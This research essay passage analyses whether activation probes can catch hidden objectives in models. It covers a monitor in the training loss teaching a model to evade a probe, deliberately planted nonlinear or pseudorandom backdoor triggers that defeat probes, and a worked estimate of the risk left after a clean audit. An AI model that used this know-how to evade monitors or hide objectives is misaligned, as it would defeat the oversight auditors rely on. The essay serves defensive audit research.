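#### A shortage of neurons

Training with a shortage of neurons also counts as unaided under the definition used so far, because the shortage doesn't reward any particular form of storage. Treating the shortage as a side pressure is still useful, because an auditor can often tell whether it applies.

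Formulas from Garg and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many neurons nonlinear decoding could save. Suppose a layer has to represent a million features with at most 10 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, an unrestricted decoder needs about 10 × ln(100,000) ≈ 115 neurons, while their upper bound for linear decoding is about 10² × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 1,400. If 100 features are active at once, these numbers become about 920 and 140,000, so the possible saving grows from a factor of 12 to a factor of 150. The constants could change all of these numbers a lot, but nonlinear decoding seems worth looking for where many features are active together.

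The onion code is the planted geometry that represents this case. The version that Csordás and colleagues built with fixed scales could serve as a testbed. Its advantage over the radius code is that we know training can produce something similar on its own.

#### A monitor in the loss

A model can learn to evade a probe on its activations if the probe's score is part of the training signal. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this circumvention in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They avoid "obfuscation" because it suggests an intent to conceal, when gradient descent only adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

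An auditor mainly needs to know what form the information takes after training. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels of monitoring, including the original probe, a linear probe refitted to the trained model, and a nonlinear probe. In their experiments on harmful answers from two language models, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 in the affected runs, while a refitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. After longer training, a nonlinear probe added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in models trained without a penalty on harmfulness.

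So in these language models the information had mostly moved to other directions, where a linear probe could still find it. The BlueDot puzzle is harder, because its solvers' new linear probes failed. However, Fel and colleagues also trained a toy network in which the encoding did become nonlinear. A linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variance in the unwanted feature, while a small neural network probe explained 99%, and the toy network still used the feature in its answers. It stored the feature approximately as a product with the features it was allowed to use, which is close to an XOR code.

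The planted radius and XOR codes therefore represent this source best. BlueDot probably used a similar pressure to produce its code, and the toy result shows that such pressure can produce a product code without anyone specifying the shape. It is unclear whether this happens in large models. Fel and colleagues found little sign of it in theirs, but they note that other forms of circumvention might appear at larger scales. Some of these results also come from a single run.

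#### Deliberate insertion

Someone who controls a model's training can choose the geometry of its encodings. Some competition entrants did this by choosing nested spherical shells, or an address that selects a neuron, and then training the model to use that encoding. How often such encodings occur in ordinary models doesn't matter to an auditor who suspects tampering, because the builder can pick whatever the auditor's tools handle worst.

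A builder could plant encodings that are harder to detect than the shells or the address scheme. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a trigger that behaves like a pseudorandom function, so no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from random ones. A nonlinear probe could memorise its training examples, but it would do no better than guessing on new inputs, because doing better would break a standard assumption of cryptography.

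### Arguments over worst-case tests

A single planted model is enough to refute a claim of completeness. If a developer claims that linear probes find every feature a model uses, the BlueDot puzzle is a counterexample even though its encoding is artificial, because the claim covers all models. This matters for proposals that rely on completeness, such as the feature-listing strategy that Smith questioned.

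Most researchers who use linear probes claim only that the probes usually work, and a counterexample doesn't refute that. But people can rely on the stronger claim, that probes find everything, without noticing. If a developer concludes that a model has no hidden objective because the probes found none, the developer must either assume that probes find everything or estimate how often they miss. A worst-case test is useful here because it rules out the assumption, so the developer has to provide the estimate.

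*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* defends worst-case reasoning more generally, because "the safety-relevant limit is defined by the worst case". It grants that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler than a pseudorandom function, but argues that this success would give a false sense of security.

That position is convincing for deliberate insertion but much less so for unaided training. The paper's argument depends on a neural network being able to represent a pseudorandom function but not learn one from a feasible number of examples. The same limit presumably applies to the audited model. If ordinary training can't produce such a trigger either, it is present only if somebody planted it. Judging every audit by this case would also make all probes equally worthless, even if one detects 90% of the likely problems and another detects 10%.

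The main objection to worst-case tests is that they don't show how often audits fail in practice. A linear probe fails on essentially every well-made radius code, but we can't infer from this how many deployed models contain one. The model-organism studies strengthen the objection, because a tool's score can change several-fold depending on how the test was built, even when the behaviour stays the same.

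Defenders of planted tests can answer that the objection applies equally to reassuring results. If a probe succeeds on 95% of organisms with linear features, that isn't its success rate in practice either. Researchers also have few alternatives, because nobody has a list of the features that a probe missed in an ordinary model. Measuring misses requires a model whose features somebody already knows.

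This answer seems right, but it limits what the tests can measure. A planted test can estimate the chance of detecting a hidden feature *given* that the model stores it in a particular form. To learn how much to trust an audit, we also need an estimate of how common each form is, which has to come from studies of training.

### What a clean audit is worth

An example with assumed numbers shows how the two estimates combine. Suppose 10% of the models that reach an auditor have a hidden objective. The audit never raises a false alarm and detects 90% of hidden objectives stored linearly, but only 10% of those stored nonlinearly.

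Out of 10,000 models, 1,000 have a hidden objective. If 1% of these objectives are nonlinear, the audit misses 99 of the 990 linear ones and 9 of the 10 nonlinear ones. The 9,000 harmless models also pass. So 108 of the 9,108 models that pass, or about 1.2%, have a hidden objective.

If 30% of the hidden objectives are nonlinear, the audit misses 70 of the 700 linear ones and 270 of the 300 nonlinear ones. Of the 9,340 models that pass, 340 then have a hidden objective, or about 3.6%.

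If a share *f* of hidden objectives is nonlinear, the audit misses a fraction *M* = 0.1 + 0.8*f* of them, and the remaining risk is 0.1*M* / (0.9 + 0.1*M*). The table gives this risk for several values of *f*, along with two variations.

| Share of hidden objectives stored nonlinearly | Original assumptions | Nonlinear detection raised to 50% | Linear detection lowered to 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
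| 1% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Under the original assumptions, linear and nonlinear objectives contribute equally to the misses when 10% of objectives are nonlinear. Below that share, the auditor gains more from improving the linear tools. At a share of 1%, raising linear detection from 90% to 95% would cut the risk from 1.2% to about 0.6%, while raising nonlinear detection from 10% to 50% would hardly change it. At a share of 30%, improving the nonlinear tools helps more, lowering the risk from 3.6% to 2.4%, compared with 3.3% for the same improvement in linear tools as before.

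The last column uses the activation oracle's average accuracy on the directly trained organisms of Szablewski and colleagues. This is only an illustration, because those organisms are small models with harmless quirks, not hidden objectives, and nobody knows whether the quirks were stored linearly. But if audits are anywhere near that unreliable, the form of storage is secondary. Raising the share of nonlinear cases from 1% to 30% increases the risk by less than one percentage point, because the audit already misses most of the linear cases.

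The 90% originally assumed may well be too high because, as Kutluozen and colleagues note, superposition can make a linear probe fail even on linearly stored features. The assumption of no false alarms matters less for interpreting a clean result. If the audit wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, the risk after a clean audit would still be about 1.2% in the 1% case, but the auditor would have to investigate 450 harmless models.

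Repeating the audit helps much more when nonlinear codes are rare. Suppose the auditor runs a second audit with the same detection rates and independent misses. At a nonlinear share of 1%, about 10 linear and 8 nonlinear objectives remain, and the risk falls to 0.2%. At 30%, about 7 linear and 243 nonlinear objectives remain, and the risk is still 2.7%. Two audits with similar tools would probably miss many of the same models, so the real improvement would be smaller in both cases.

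The auditor's choice of *f* should therefore depend on the model's history. For a transformer trained without any penalty on its activations, a low value seems reasonable, because researchers have rarely found such codes. If the developer used a linear monitor as part of the training signal, the auditor should fit new probes instead of reusing that monitor, and should assume a higher value. If someone who wanted to hide an objective controlled the training and knew which tools the auditor would use, the bottom row applies. A clean audit with the original detection rates then lowers the risk only from 10% to 9.1%.
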